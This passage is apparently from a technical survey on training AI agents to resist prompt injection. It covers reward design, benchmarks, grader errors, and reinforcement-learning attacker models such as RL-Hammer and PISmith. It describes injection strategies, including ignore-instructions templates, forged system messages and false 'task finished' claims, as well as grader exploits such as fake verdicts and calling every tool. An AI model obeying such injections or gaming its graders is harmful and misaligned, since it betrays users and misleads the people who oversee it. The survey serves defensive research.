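where z(x) is x minus its group average, divided by its own standard deviation. (If every value is the same, z is 0.) In the group with four summaries and one leak, U contributes nothing, and the leak's advantage becomes −1.73λ, so a higher λ now has a stronger effect. This change also made training more stable in the gridworld. *Safety as a Budget* likewise keeps λ in the advantage and, together with the corrected scores, reports that harmful responses on held-out tests fell from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%.

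Separate normalisation also helps when the rewards have different scales. The next table applies Yang and colleagues' scores to an invented group of four responses to an injection. One column shows the scores added and then normalised, as in ordinary GRPO, and the other shows them normalised separately before they are added.

| Response | Safety score | Progress score | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
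|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the injection, advances the task | 2 | 1.2 | +0.87 | +1.96 |
| Refuses the injection, makes no progress | 2 | −0.15 | +0.62 | +1.11 |
| Refuses the injection, wastes the step | 2 | −2.5 | +0.18 | −0.38 |
| Obeys the injection, wastes the step | −8 | −2.5 | −1.68 | −2.69 |

If the scores are added before they are normalised, the −8 lowers the average so much that even a wasted step has a positive advantage. Normalising each score before adding gives progress enough weight to make the wasted step's advantage negative. Yang and colleagues do this with a method called GDPO.

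*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and showed that adding rewards before normalising them discards information. In a group of two rollouts, with one point available for security and one for completion, GRPO produces the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2. A refusal that beats a hijacked rollout is therefore reinforced as strongly as a safe completion that beats one. With separate normalisation, the safe completion is reinforced twice as strongly as the refusal. GDPO was tested on tool calling without attacks. In five training runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored higher than GRPO on both correct calls and correct format. A simpler fix, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed on format.

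Separate normalisation removes much of the severity that Yang and colleagues built into the −8. If a group contains only two different safety scores, standardising them gives the same result whether the lower one is −8 or −1. The size of the penalty affects the safety part of the advantage only in groups that also contain an unclear verdict. A developer who wants violations to count for more has to apply the weight after normalising.

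Some ties also remain under GDPO. Liu and colleagues say that it gives non-zero advantages to three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, such as two safe refusals and one rollout that completes both tasks. With equal weights, however, each rollout's two advantages cancel when added. Weighting security more or less heavily than completion would break the tie.

Weighting the objectives may not be enough when one is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues found that models often pursue the easier reward whatever its weight, and that giving the easier reward only when the model has met the harder objective works better. An agent can easily avoid violations by stopping, so here the method would reward security only when the agent also completes the user task, which is the gated reward again.

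### Groups with nothing to compare

If every rollout in a group has the same U and the same V, all the advantages are 0, whichever normalisation method is used. If every rollout resists the attack but only some finish the task, the agent still learns about finishing from the group, but V contributes nothing to the advantages.

The form of the reward also affects which groups of rollouts provide a training signal. Suppose an agent refuses in two rollouts, is hijacked in two others and completes the task in none. Under the gate, all four score 0, so the agent learns nothing from the group. With an additive penalty, the refusals have an advantage of +1 and the hijacked rollouts −1. So if an agent cannot yet complete its tasks under attack, the gate may provide no training signal, while the penalty provides one that favours refusal.

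As an agent improves, informative groups become rare. If each rollout has an independent chance v of a violation, a group of G rollouts contains both violations and safe rollouts with probability

1 − vᴳ − (1 − v)ᴳ

For groups of eight, this is over 99% when v is 50%, about 15% when v is 2%, and less than 1% when v is 0.1%. When v is low, most of the computation goes into attacks that no longer teach the agent anything about security.

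Wang and colleagues respond by giving more weight to tasks on which the agent's rewards vary more. For each task, they measure the standard deviation σ of the rewards and compare it with the average σ of the other tasks generated from the same starting point. Tasks with a σ above that average get a weight above 1 in the update, and the rest get a weight below 1. The weighting cannot create a signal for tasks where σ is 0, so training still needs new attacks.

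PPO, the older algorithm, compares each rollout's reward with a second network's prediction, so it can learn even when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. If the network expects a reward of 0.5 and the agent is hijacked every time, each rollout still falls short of the prediction. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with both algorithms, using their tiered reward and prewritten attacks, then tested it against a trained attacker that adapts its injections during the task. ASR fell from 41.3% before training to 31.0% with PPO and 39.8% with GRPO. Safe completion rose from 39.6% to 46.7% with PPO but fell to 36.9% with GRPO. Uniform groups may explain part of the difference, but Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and each result comes from a single trained model.

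### Clean tasks in the mixture

On a task without an injection, V is normally 0, so the gated reward and the additive penalty both reduce to U. Refusing gets a reward of 0 and finishing gets 1, so training on any group that contains both outcomes pushes the agent towards finishing.

If every training task contained an attack, the agent could learn to stop whenever a tool result contains an instruction, or to ignore all such instructions. Ignoring them all would earn the full gated reward as long as the user task never depended on one. But this habit would cause trouble later, when a genuine tool returned an error asking for a missing date. Clean tasks can reduce the reward for ignoring every instruction, especially if they include harmless tool results like this error.

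Clean tasks also allow a larger penalty. Suppose an agent cannot tell attacked inboxes from clean ones, and half of them are clean. If it still completes 60% of its attempts and commits violations in 20% of the attacked ones, its overall violation rate is only 10%, and the limit on λ rises from 3 to 6. Clean tasks don't help in this way if the agent can easily recognise them, because it can complete those and still refuse the suspicious ones.

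Yang and colleagues reserve a quarter of their training prompts for clean tasks by default. Wang and colleagues start from 6,000 benign and 6,000 adversarial task seeds. The right proportion of clean tasks probably depends on how readily the agent already refuses, since a clean task that it always completes produces no update.

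## Test environments and graders

To determine whether the agent completed the user task (U) and whether it broke a security rule (V), a developer runs the agent in a simulated workspace and has a grader examine the result. The calculations so far assumed that the grader is always correct. If it makes a mistake, training can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

### Building a simulated workspace

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) represents each workspace as a set of data objects, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, filled with invented emails, events and files. The tools are ordinary functions that read or change these objects. When the agent calls the tool for sending money, a new transaction appears in the fake bank.

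Each user task has a utility function, which uses the agent's answer and any changes to the workspace during the run to check whether the agent did what the user asked. Each injection task has a security function, which checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The workspace contains placeholders for injections in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task also comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which helps developers put the injection in data that the agent will read.

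To run a test, the software fills a placeholder with an injection, gives the agent the user's instruction, waits until the agent stops and then runs both functions. *SecPO* (2026), a study of adversarial training, uses a new environment for each candidate injection, so a payment made in one attempt cannot affect how the next is graded.

A badly placed injection can make a task impossible. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill. Even an agent that ignored the injection could not pay that bill. Such a task is also useless for training with the gated reward, because every rollout scores 0.

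OpenAI builds attack environments for *GPT-Red* by converting tasks it already uses to train agents. The software interrupts a tool call and lets the attacker model edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models check that the edit follows the rules, such as matching the format the tool would return. A replacement image must preserve the facts that the user's task requires. The attacker receives no reward for an invalid attack.

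### Benchmarks

AgentDojo is the most widely used of several benchmarks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduce two of the newer ones.

| Benchmark | Size | What the agent works in | Measures usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 user tasks, 629 attack cases | Four workspaces with working tools | Yes |
| AgentDyn | 60 user tasks, 560 attack cases | Three workspaces with working tools | Yes |
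| InjecAgent | 1,054 attack cases | A single prepared tool result | No |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 attack cases | Tools with fixed responses | Yes, but poorly |
| AutoDojo | Six of the seven task suites in AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same workspaces, with adaptive injections | Yes |
| ToolHazard-Bench | 87 user tasks, six attack styles | 28 automatically built workspaces | Yes |

AgentDojo's 629 cases come from pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workspace. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which make 144 cases. *SecOPD* (2026), another study of training against injections, lists 949 cases in version 1.2.1. The office workspace grew from 240 cases to 560, which raised its share of the total from 38% to 59%, so average ASRs from the two versions are not directly comparable.

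*SecOPD* and *SecPO* also run AgentDojo with a setting that repeats the user's request after each tool result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that this setting alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 57.69% to 27.82%. A low ASR with this setting therefore reflects both the training and the repeated request.

Li and colleagues criticise AgentDojo for making defence too easy. An agent can plan most of the tasks before reading any outside data, and only 6 of the 97 require it to change its plan. The data also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can ignore every instruction in them with little loss in task performance. In AgentDyn, every user task depends on at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.49 in AgentDojo.

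Researchers can also use a benchmark for training, which makes the test results harder to interpret. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker model on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks and tested it on the whole benchmark. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, at least one of ten injections succeeded in 58.3% of GitHub cases and 31.7% of shopping cases. The overall figure of 45.0% combines workspaces used to train the attacker with workspaces that were not.

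InjecAgent (2024) covers 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). It gives the model one prepared tool result containing an injection. It measures the attack success rate (ASR) but not the model's usefulness.

In Agent Security Bench, the agent splits each user task in two and chooses tools for each part. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection and counts any call to it as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose freely from a full set of tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Most of the original successes resulted from the benchmark's design. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench and recommend a corrected version of AgentDojo.

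*AutoDojo* keeps the workspaces but replaces the fixed injections with ones written by a language model. The model examines a ranked list of earlier attempts, diagnoses why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. Each injection is tested on all the user tasks in which the agent reads the same planted text, and its score is the number of those tasks in which the agent obeys it. This favours injections that work whatever the user asks.

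### Building environments automatically

Mou and colleagues use language models to build workspaces from two existing datasets of tool-use requests. A model infers what kind of system a request implies, such as hospital billing or railway booking, and specifies its data, rules and tools. It then turns the specification into a working program. One agent tries the tools while another checks that the results obey the rules. Workspaces that score too low are dropped.

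To find places for injections, the software searches for free-text fields that one tool can write and another can read. It keeps the fields that an agent reads when it does the user task without an attack. Of 191 working environments, 60 remained for training and 28 for testing. Building an environment costs about $0.59, and each attack adds about $0.05.

GPT-4.1-mini divides each task into conditions and writes a function to check each one. The score is the share of conditions that hold at the end of the run. For reinforcement learning, Mou and colleagues subtract the injection task's score from the user task's score, which is the additive penalty with λ = 1, except that both scores can be fractions. An agent that completes the user task but satisfies half the attacker's conditions earns 0.5. Because the functions check only the final state, a condition that was true from the start counts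 as satisfied even if the agent does nothing.

Three master's students reviewed the test environments. On one sampled run per task, the grading functions agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time. The review did not cover the 60 training environments, whose grading functions supplied the reward. The training still carried over to AgentDojo, where Qwen3-8B's attack success rate fell from 29.16% to 18.34%, compared with 27.08% after similar training without attacks. It also helped against attack styles left out of training.

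### A leak that the check misses

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and an injection tells it to transfer money to the attacker. The security function checks for a transfer to the attacker's account. In one rollout, the agent pays the bill and makes no such transfer. But it follows the injection's recommendation to look up the supplier in an online directory, and includes the user's account number in the search query. The attacker runs the directory and can read the query.

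The security function finds no forbidden transfer, so V is 0. Inspecting the workspace more thoroughly would not help, because a search does not change any balance, file or mailbox.

Suppose this rollout belongs to a group of four. One of the others pays the bill safely, and two make the forbidden transfer without paying the bill. With a correct grader, the gated reward is 1 for the safe payment and 0 for the other three, which gives the leak an advantage of −0.58. With the narrow check, the leak also gets a reward of 1, so it and the safe payment both have an advantage of +1, and training makes the leak more likely.

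The developer could record every outgoing request and search it for the account number. That would catch this leak but miss one in which the agent wrote the digits as words. It would also penalise the agent for giving the number to the bank, unless the rule took the recipient into account.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it can miss | What it can wrongly punish |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the final state | Leaks and failed attempts that leave no trace | Correct work that changes the state in an unexpected way |
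| Rule on tool-call text | Harm done through permitted calls | Harmless calls that match the rule |
| Trained classifier | Attacks unlike its training examples | Helpful instructions that resemble attacks |
| Language-model judge | Violations that look legitimate or come with misleading text | Ambiguous but safe behaviour |

Checks on the final state take little compute and give the same result every time. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), AgentDyn's security check compares the environment before and after the attack without calling a language model. Such checks can miss failed attempts to carry out an attack. AgentDojo counts an attack only if the attacker's goal is achieved with the right details, so an agent that tries to obey but sends the money to the wrong account passes as secure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a second, relaxed score that includes failed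 attempts. This score seems the better basis for a security penalty, since an agent that tries to carry out an attack shouldn't be rewarded for getting a detail wrong.

*Render Before Reading* also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacks with the default prompt. This result was misleading, because the model's records showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The experimenters added a prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act.

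Final-state checks can also mark good work as a failure. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The utility function required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such checks along with the badly placed injections, and GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Part of the rise may come from a change in how utility under attack was defined, because Debenedetti and colleagues meant it to exclude runs in which the attack caused side effects.

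Even simpler graders apply rules to the text of tool calls. Agent Security Bench counts any call to an attacker's tool as a violation, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that several of these tools do something harmless. Such rules cannot be used to determine whether a permitted call, such as the search in the electricity example, serves the user or the attacker.

Trained classifiers usually work as filters on incoming text. A positive result shows that an injection is present, not that the agent obeyed it, so using a classifier as the grader could penalise an agent that handled the injection correctly. Classifiers also produce both false positives and false negatives. On AgentDyn, ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced utility to nearly zero because they blocked helpful instructions. AutoDojo's adaptive injections got past PIGuard more often on GPT-4o-mini, where the attack success rate reached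 28.0%, than on DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

A language-model judge can assess the whole rollout and make finer distinctions. The judge in *AgentArmor* (2025) separates complete attacks from those in which the agent carried out only some of the steps, or all of them with wrong details, so it would catch the transfer to the wrong account. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, checks the final state first and uses a judge only when the result is ambiguous.

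### How often judges are wrong

In *MobileWorldSafety*, a human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injection before stopping. *SynChain* (2026) had people review 100 records without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and in the other four the judge had reported an attack that did not succeed.

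A judge's accuracy depends on the type of attack. *TAMAS* (2025), which tests multi-agent systems, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 140 logs. The judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 100% for indirect prompt injection but 75% for agents that contradict each other.

Human graders also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *ASPI* (2026) tested agents that could ask the user for clarification, and measured agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one condition, kappa was 0.911 between two language models, 0.873 between people and models, and 0.801 among people. In another condition, the two models agreed perfectly, but almost no attacks succeeded, so there was little to disagree about.

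Even a low false-alarm rate matters more as the agent improves and violations become rarer. Suppose a judge catches every violation but also flags 4% of safe rollouts. If 1% of rollouts contain a violation, about 5% are penalized, and about four in five of those are safe. If the judge wrongly flags one rollout in a group of eight and the other seven succeed, the gated reward gives the flagged rollout an advantage of −2.65, the same as a real failure would receive.

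Errors in measuring usefulness can make security training appear to reduce a model's usefulness more than it does. *SecOPD* includes a manual audit of 46 mathematics problems that a model solved before security training and apparently failed afterwards. In 12 cases the answer was correct, but the grader had failed to extract it or had rejected its format. Only four involved a reasoning error. The audit covered only apparent losses, so it could not reveal grading errors that made the loss look smaller.

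### Exploiting the grader

Random grading errors partly cancel out over many rollouts. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can find the behaviour that triggers them and make it more common. A bad grader can also inflate the score of an agent that wasn't trained on it. In Agent Security Bench, the usefulness score depends on whether the agent called certain tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Llama 70B could get a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step.

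Researchers have documented exploitation during training more clearly for attackers than for the agents they attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker model trained against a defence called StruQ could choose both the text the target was supposed to produce and the prompt around it. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned high scores but provided no meaningful evidence about the defence.

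Similarly, He and colleagues observe that attackers rewarded for varied wording can earn that reward by rephrasing one strategy or adding irrelevant text. When OpenAI trains GPT-Red to write jailbreaks, it guards against a related trick with a filter that rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a translation.

Benchmark checks can serve directly as training rewards. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains a small attacker model with rewards based on the results of AgentDojo's utility and security functions. Any fault in those functions affects both what the attacker learns and the reported attack success rate.

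Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge, a weakness that ordinary code does not have. AgentArmor's judge receives the injected prompt along with the agent's actions, which gives it the attacker's goal but also exposes it to the attacker's wording. In training, the developer knows the injection task and could describe it to the judge in neutral terms.

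The agent could also learn to influence the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies this in reinforcement learning on questions with reference answers, not in security training. The exploits it tests include answers that contain a fake verdict from the grader and answers that claim to be authoritatively correct. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model produces it and receives a reward for it. For one judge, the study estimated that two kinds of exploit would earn fewer than 0.17 rewards per training step, but it did not run training against that judge. An agent that reads injections could also pick up exploits from them, since an attacker can write a fake verdict into the data and the agent may copy it into its answer.

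## Generating attacks for training

An agent learns to resist injections only by training on ones that sometimes succeed against it, so a developer needs a steady supply of attacks that work on the current agent. The simplest source is a template, a fixed text with a gap for the injection task. AgentDojo includes several, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions and an imitation of a system message. Filling the gap with each injection task quickly produces hundreds of attacked tasks. He et al. list several earlier defences trained on templates or handwritten injections, including Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to ignore instructions in tool results.

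Templates often fail against newer models. *Learning to Inject* tested six AgentDojo templates and found that the best one succeeded in 23.60% of cases on Gemini-2.5-flash, but none succeeded in more than 1.60% on GPT-5-nano. When attacks almost never succeed, a security penalty rarely applies. Training on a few fixed wordings may also teach the agent to recognise only those wordings.

A developer can instead search for an attack on each task by rewriting an injection until it works. He et al. consider this too compute-intensive for building a training set, because a search can take hundreds of agent runs per task. Training an attacker model spreads this compute across tasks, since what the model learns on one task helps it attack others.

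### Training an attacker model

The attacker starts as an ordinary language model, often a small one, though He et al. start with a copy of the agent. One training step for the email example works as follows.

1. The attacker receives the injection task, which is to get the tax documents forwarded, and writes a group of candidate injections.
2. Software plants each candidate in its own copy of the inbox, and the agent carries out the user's request there.
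3. A grader gives the candidate a reward of 1 if the agent forwards the documents and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and updates the attacker to make the successful wordings more likely.

The agent's weights stay fixed throughout.

To build a training set, a developer saves every candidate attack that worked at any point, along with its user task and injection task, and then trains the agent on this collection. A developer who only wants to test an agent can keep the final attacker and discard the candidates it wrote along the way.

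OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train the attacker for its browser agent. ITPro quotes the company as saying it prioritizes attacks that currently defeat the agent.

### When almost every attempt fails

An attacker learns less from a better-defended agent because fewer of its attacks succeed. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that plain GRPO reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B, an undefended 2024 model, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defences. Against such models, most groups of sampled attacks contain no success, so the attacker learns nothing from them, a problem known as sparse reward.

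People who build jailbreaks can partly avoid the problem by measuring how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. This probability can rise gradually, long before the model complies. *Learning to Inject* argues that this measure is a poor guide for prompt injection, where the agent must make a particular tool call with the right details. An agent that is more likely to agree may still send the documents to an address other than the attacker's.

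Wen and colleagues' method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker against an easy model and a well-defended one simultaneously. A candidate receives a reward of 1 if it defeats both, α if it defeats only the defended model, 1 − α if it defeats only the easy one, and 0 if it defeats neither, where α is between 0 and 1. The easy model provides a reward signal from early in training. Starting on the easy model and switching later did not work, because the attacker became too specialised. An attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 0% on GPT-4o. But partway through training on the easy model alone, the attacker sometimes wrote injections that also worked on the defended model, and joint training rewards these as soon as they appear.

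RL-Hammer also drops the usual term that keeps a model close to its starting point, because an attacker doesn't need to preserve other abilities. It rewards only injections in a required format, which stops the attacker from producing endless text. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the format separately, the attacker learned the format at the expense of the attack.

In October 2025, RL-Hammer achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5, models OpenAI has since replaced. These results come from InjecAgent, where the agent could choose between only two tools, the user's and the attacker's. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer's ASR on GPT-4o was 51%. GPT-4o completed only 63% of the same injection tasks when it received them as ordinary user requests, so the attack came fairly close to the limit of what the agent could do.

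In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) train an attacker against the defended model alone and change how GRPO handles rare successes. The first of two problems they identify is a loss of entropy, a measure of how varied a model's word choices are. When only a few candidates have ever worked, GRPO keeps reinforcing their wording, so the candidates become more alike and the attacker stops finding anything new. *PISmith* therefore adds an entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a set level, and makes the bonus larger when fewer attacks are succeeding.

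The second problem is that failures dilute the lesson from a success. In a group with one success in eight, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures have −2.65 between them. Half the update therefore goes into avoiding wordings that failed, which gives the attacker little idea of what would work. PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ

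where r̄ is the share of candidates that succeeded, τ is a threshold and γ_max is the largest multiplier, for example 5. Above the threshold, the multiplier is 1. If τ were 50%, γ would be 4 for this group, and the success would have an advantage of about +10.6.

Yin and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Meta-SecAlign-8B, using question answering and other text tasks without tools. The average ASR on a single attempt was 5% with plain GRPO, 9% with the multiplier alone, 57% with the entropy bonus alone and 87% with both. RL-Hammer reached 48%. The multiplier helps little until some of the attacker's attempts succeed.

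AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, gives failed attacks different rewards. It keeps the best injection found so far and prompts GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each new candidate is more likely to succeed. The probability of a "yes" is the candidate's comparison score, and the reward combines it with scores for the attack's success and for the user task. If four candidates fail with comparison scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and their other scores are equal, their advantages are about −1.18, −0.39, 0 and +1.57, so the attacker can learn from the group. Without the comparison scores, all four advantages would be zero.

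The comparison is only a prediction, and an attacker could learn to score well on it without getting closer to a working attack. AutoInject adjusts the weight of the comparison during training so that it doesn't outweigh real outcomes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing the comparison reduced ASR on GPT-5-nano from 36.57% to 25.00%. On GPT-4.1-nano, where most attacks succeeded anyway, ASR fell only from 97.69% to 95.14%.

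Zhang and colleagues take a more familiar approach to sparse rewards and begin with supervised fine-tuning on successful attacks written by larger models.

| Method | Target | Benchmark | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer, October 2025 | GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 98% |
| RL-Hammer, October 2025 | GPT-5 | InjecAgent | 72% |
| RL-Hammer, October 2025 | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 51% |
| AutoInject, February 2026 | Gemini-2.5-flash | AgentDojo | 58.00% |
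| AutoInject, February 2026 | GPT-5-nano | AgentDojo | 11.49% |
| AutoInject, February 2026 | Meta-SecAlign-70B | Hardest AgentDojo tasks | 21.88% |
| PISmith, March 2026 | GPT-5-nano | InjecAgent | 95% |
| PISmith, March 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 62% |
| PISmith, March 2026 | GPT-5-nano | AgentDojo | 24% |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because AutoInject trains afresh on each pair of user task and injection task, with up to 260 attempts, while the PISmith figures are for a single attempt by an attacker that has finished training. The results also depend heavily on the training tasks. When Yin and colleagues added tasks from AgentDyn to PISmith's training, its ASR on GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52%.

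### Many attacks, few strategies

An attacker model rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second strategy once the first one works. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer usually settled on one pattern and used it for every injection task. Some of its attacks placed the same sentences before and after the attacker's request, so anyone could reuse those sentences without the attacker model. Training had in effect produced another template, although a run with a different random seed could produce a different one.

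This collapse onto a few strategies limits what the agent can learn. Suppose a collection has thousands of injections that all contain the claim that the user's task is finished. Once the agent reliably ignores that claim, it learns nothing from the remaining copies, and it has had no practice with an injection disguised as workflow metadata.

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety, and Wen and colleagues tried several ways of measuring it. One was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. With a BLEU reward, the overlap between injections fell from 0.56 to 0.02 while ASR stayed at 100%, but the attacker had mostly changed the letter case and wording. Another reward used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the attacker responded by putting irrelevant questions in front of the same core injection. A language-model judge also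 missed this repetition. Its similarity rating fell from 0.96 to 0.01 under the embedding reward, although human readers could see that the strategy hadn't changed.

PISmith's entropy bonus encourages varied word choices, which an attacker can produce without changing strategy. He et al. point out that the bonus shrinks to a small base value once enough attacks succeed. The bonus therefore helps the attacker find a first strategy but gives it much less incentive to find a second.

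Research on jailbreaks and other harmful prompts has had a similar problem. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains an attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so two equally successful strategies should appear equally often. An attacker that maximises its average reward can drop one of them without lowering that average. But *Active Attacks* (2025) found that earlier attackers trained to sample in proportion to reward still converged on a few easily found kinds of attack. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded attacks whose embeddings differed from a reference set. In one configuration this improved success outside the training domain, but in another, training failed completely.

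*CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that embeddings are a poor measure of variety because they reflect the attacker's goal as well as the strategy. An injection that asks for tax documents and one that asks for a payment will have different embeddings even if both claim that the user's task is finished. *CoFiBreak* instead rewards coverage of a fixed list of strategies, and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative. However, the list cannot grow during training, so it omits any strategy that nobody has thought of.

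### Comparing two attack collections

He et al. tested whether an attacker that breaks more training tasks also produces better training data. They ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, for 250 training steps each against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 560 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDyn. They then trained each model on each attacker's successful attacks, once by reinforcement learning with the gated reward and once by supervised fine-tuning. The two models and two training methods gave four settings for comparing the attackers' data.

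The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks not included in training. ChatInject is a static attack that forges chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are adaptive and make up to about 250 attempts on each pair. TAP explores a tree of rewritten injections and drops the weak branches. The genetic search changes promising candidates over many generations. The worst-case ASR is the highest of the three results.

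| Agent | Attacks from | Training pairs compromised | Attacks collected | Worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning | Worst-case ASR after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

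On Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised about twice as many training pairs as RL-Hammer, yet reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent. PISmith's attacks also led to a higher worst-case ASR than RL-Hammer's in both Llama settings. They led to a lower one only in supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B.

The test is small, so each task pair is worth 2.5 percentage points. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives the main result as 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The gaps in the other three settings are only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level if we treat the two results as independent samples. The claim that PISmith's attacks make worse training data therefore rests mainly on one comparison. The evidence better supports the more modest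 conclusion that thousands of extra successful attacks need not make an agent any safer.

The absolute rates are a poor guide to how often these agents would fail in general, because they come only from pairs on which static attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues chose ten such pairs from each AgentDojo workspace, since running both adaptive attacks on their full set of 420 pairs could have taken over 200,000 agent runs for each defence. They describe the resulting 40 pairs as a stress test.

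Help Net Security suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered, because the number of successful attacks mostly reflects how much effort the testers put in.

### Rewarding new strategies

In response, He and colleagues developed PIPETTE's attack generator, which gives the attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that use an unfamiliar strategy. It works in four steps.

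**Extracting strategies.** A small language model reads each successful injection and identifies every strategy in it. For each strategy, the model records a short name, the relevant passage and an explanation of how the passage diverts the agent. The explanation leaves out details of the task, such as email addresses and account numbers, so two injections with different goals can have the same explanation.

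**Learning a dictionary.** An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The software then looks for 32 basic vectors that can approximately reproduce all the explanations, using only a few for each. It does this by minimising

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Here X contains the explanation vectors, D contains the 32 dictionary entries, and Γ contains the amount of each entry used in each explanation. The first term is large when the dictionary reproduces the explanations badly. The second term increases with the amounts in Γ, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A language model then names and describes each entry based on the records that best match it. One entry covers injections that falsely claim the current task is finished, and another covers injections disguised as workflow metadata.

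**Scoring new attacks.** When a new injection succeeds, the software finds the five dictionary entries that best match its strategies. A language-model grader rates how fully they explain the way the injection works. After rescaling, this gives an explainability score, ES, from 0 for an entirely new strategy to 1 for a familiar one. Because the grader considers several entries together, an attacker can't get a high reward just by combining two known strategies. The coverage reward is

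r_cov = S(1 − ES)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. Nonsense may be hard to explain, but it earns nothing unless it hijacks the agent.

**Rebuilding the dictionary.** Every 25 training steps, the software relearns the dictionary, keeping the old records and adding new ones from attacks with an ES below 0.5. If the dictionary were fixed, the attacker could find one new strategy and keep repeating it. If the software kept only recent records, the attacker could return to an old strategy that the dictionary no longer covered.

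PIPETTE normalises the attack reward and the coverage reward separately, then gives coverage half the weight. It also gives a small reward for correct format. Suppose two candidates in a group of four succeed with a familiar strategy, one succeeds with a new strategy and one fails. If ES is 1 for the familiar strategy and 0 for the new one, the results are as follows.

| Candidate | Attack reward | Coverage reward | Combined advantage |
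|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with a familiar strategy | 1 | 0 | +0.29 |
| Succeeds with a familiar strategy | 1 | 0 | +0.29 |
| Succeeds with a new strategy | 1 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Fails | 0 | 0 | −2.02 |

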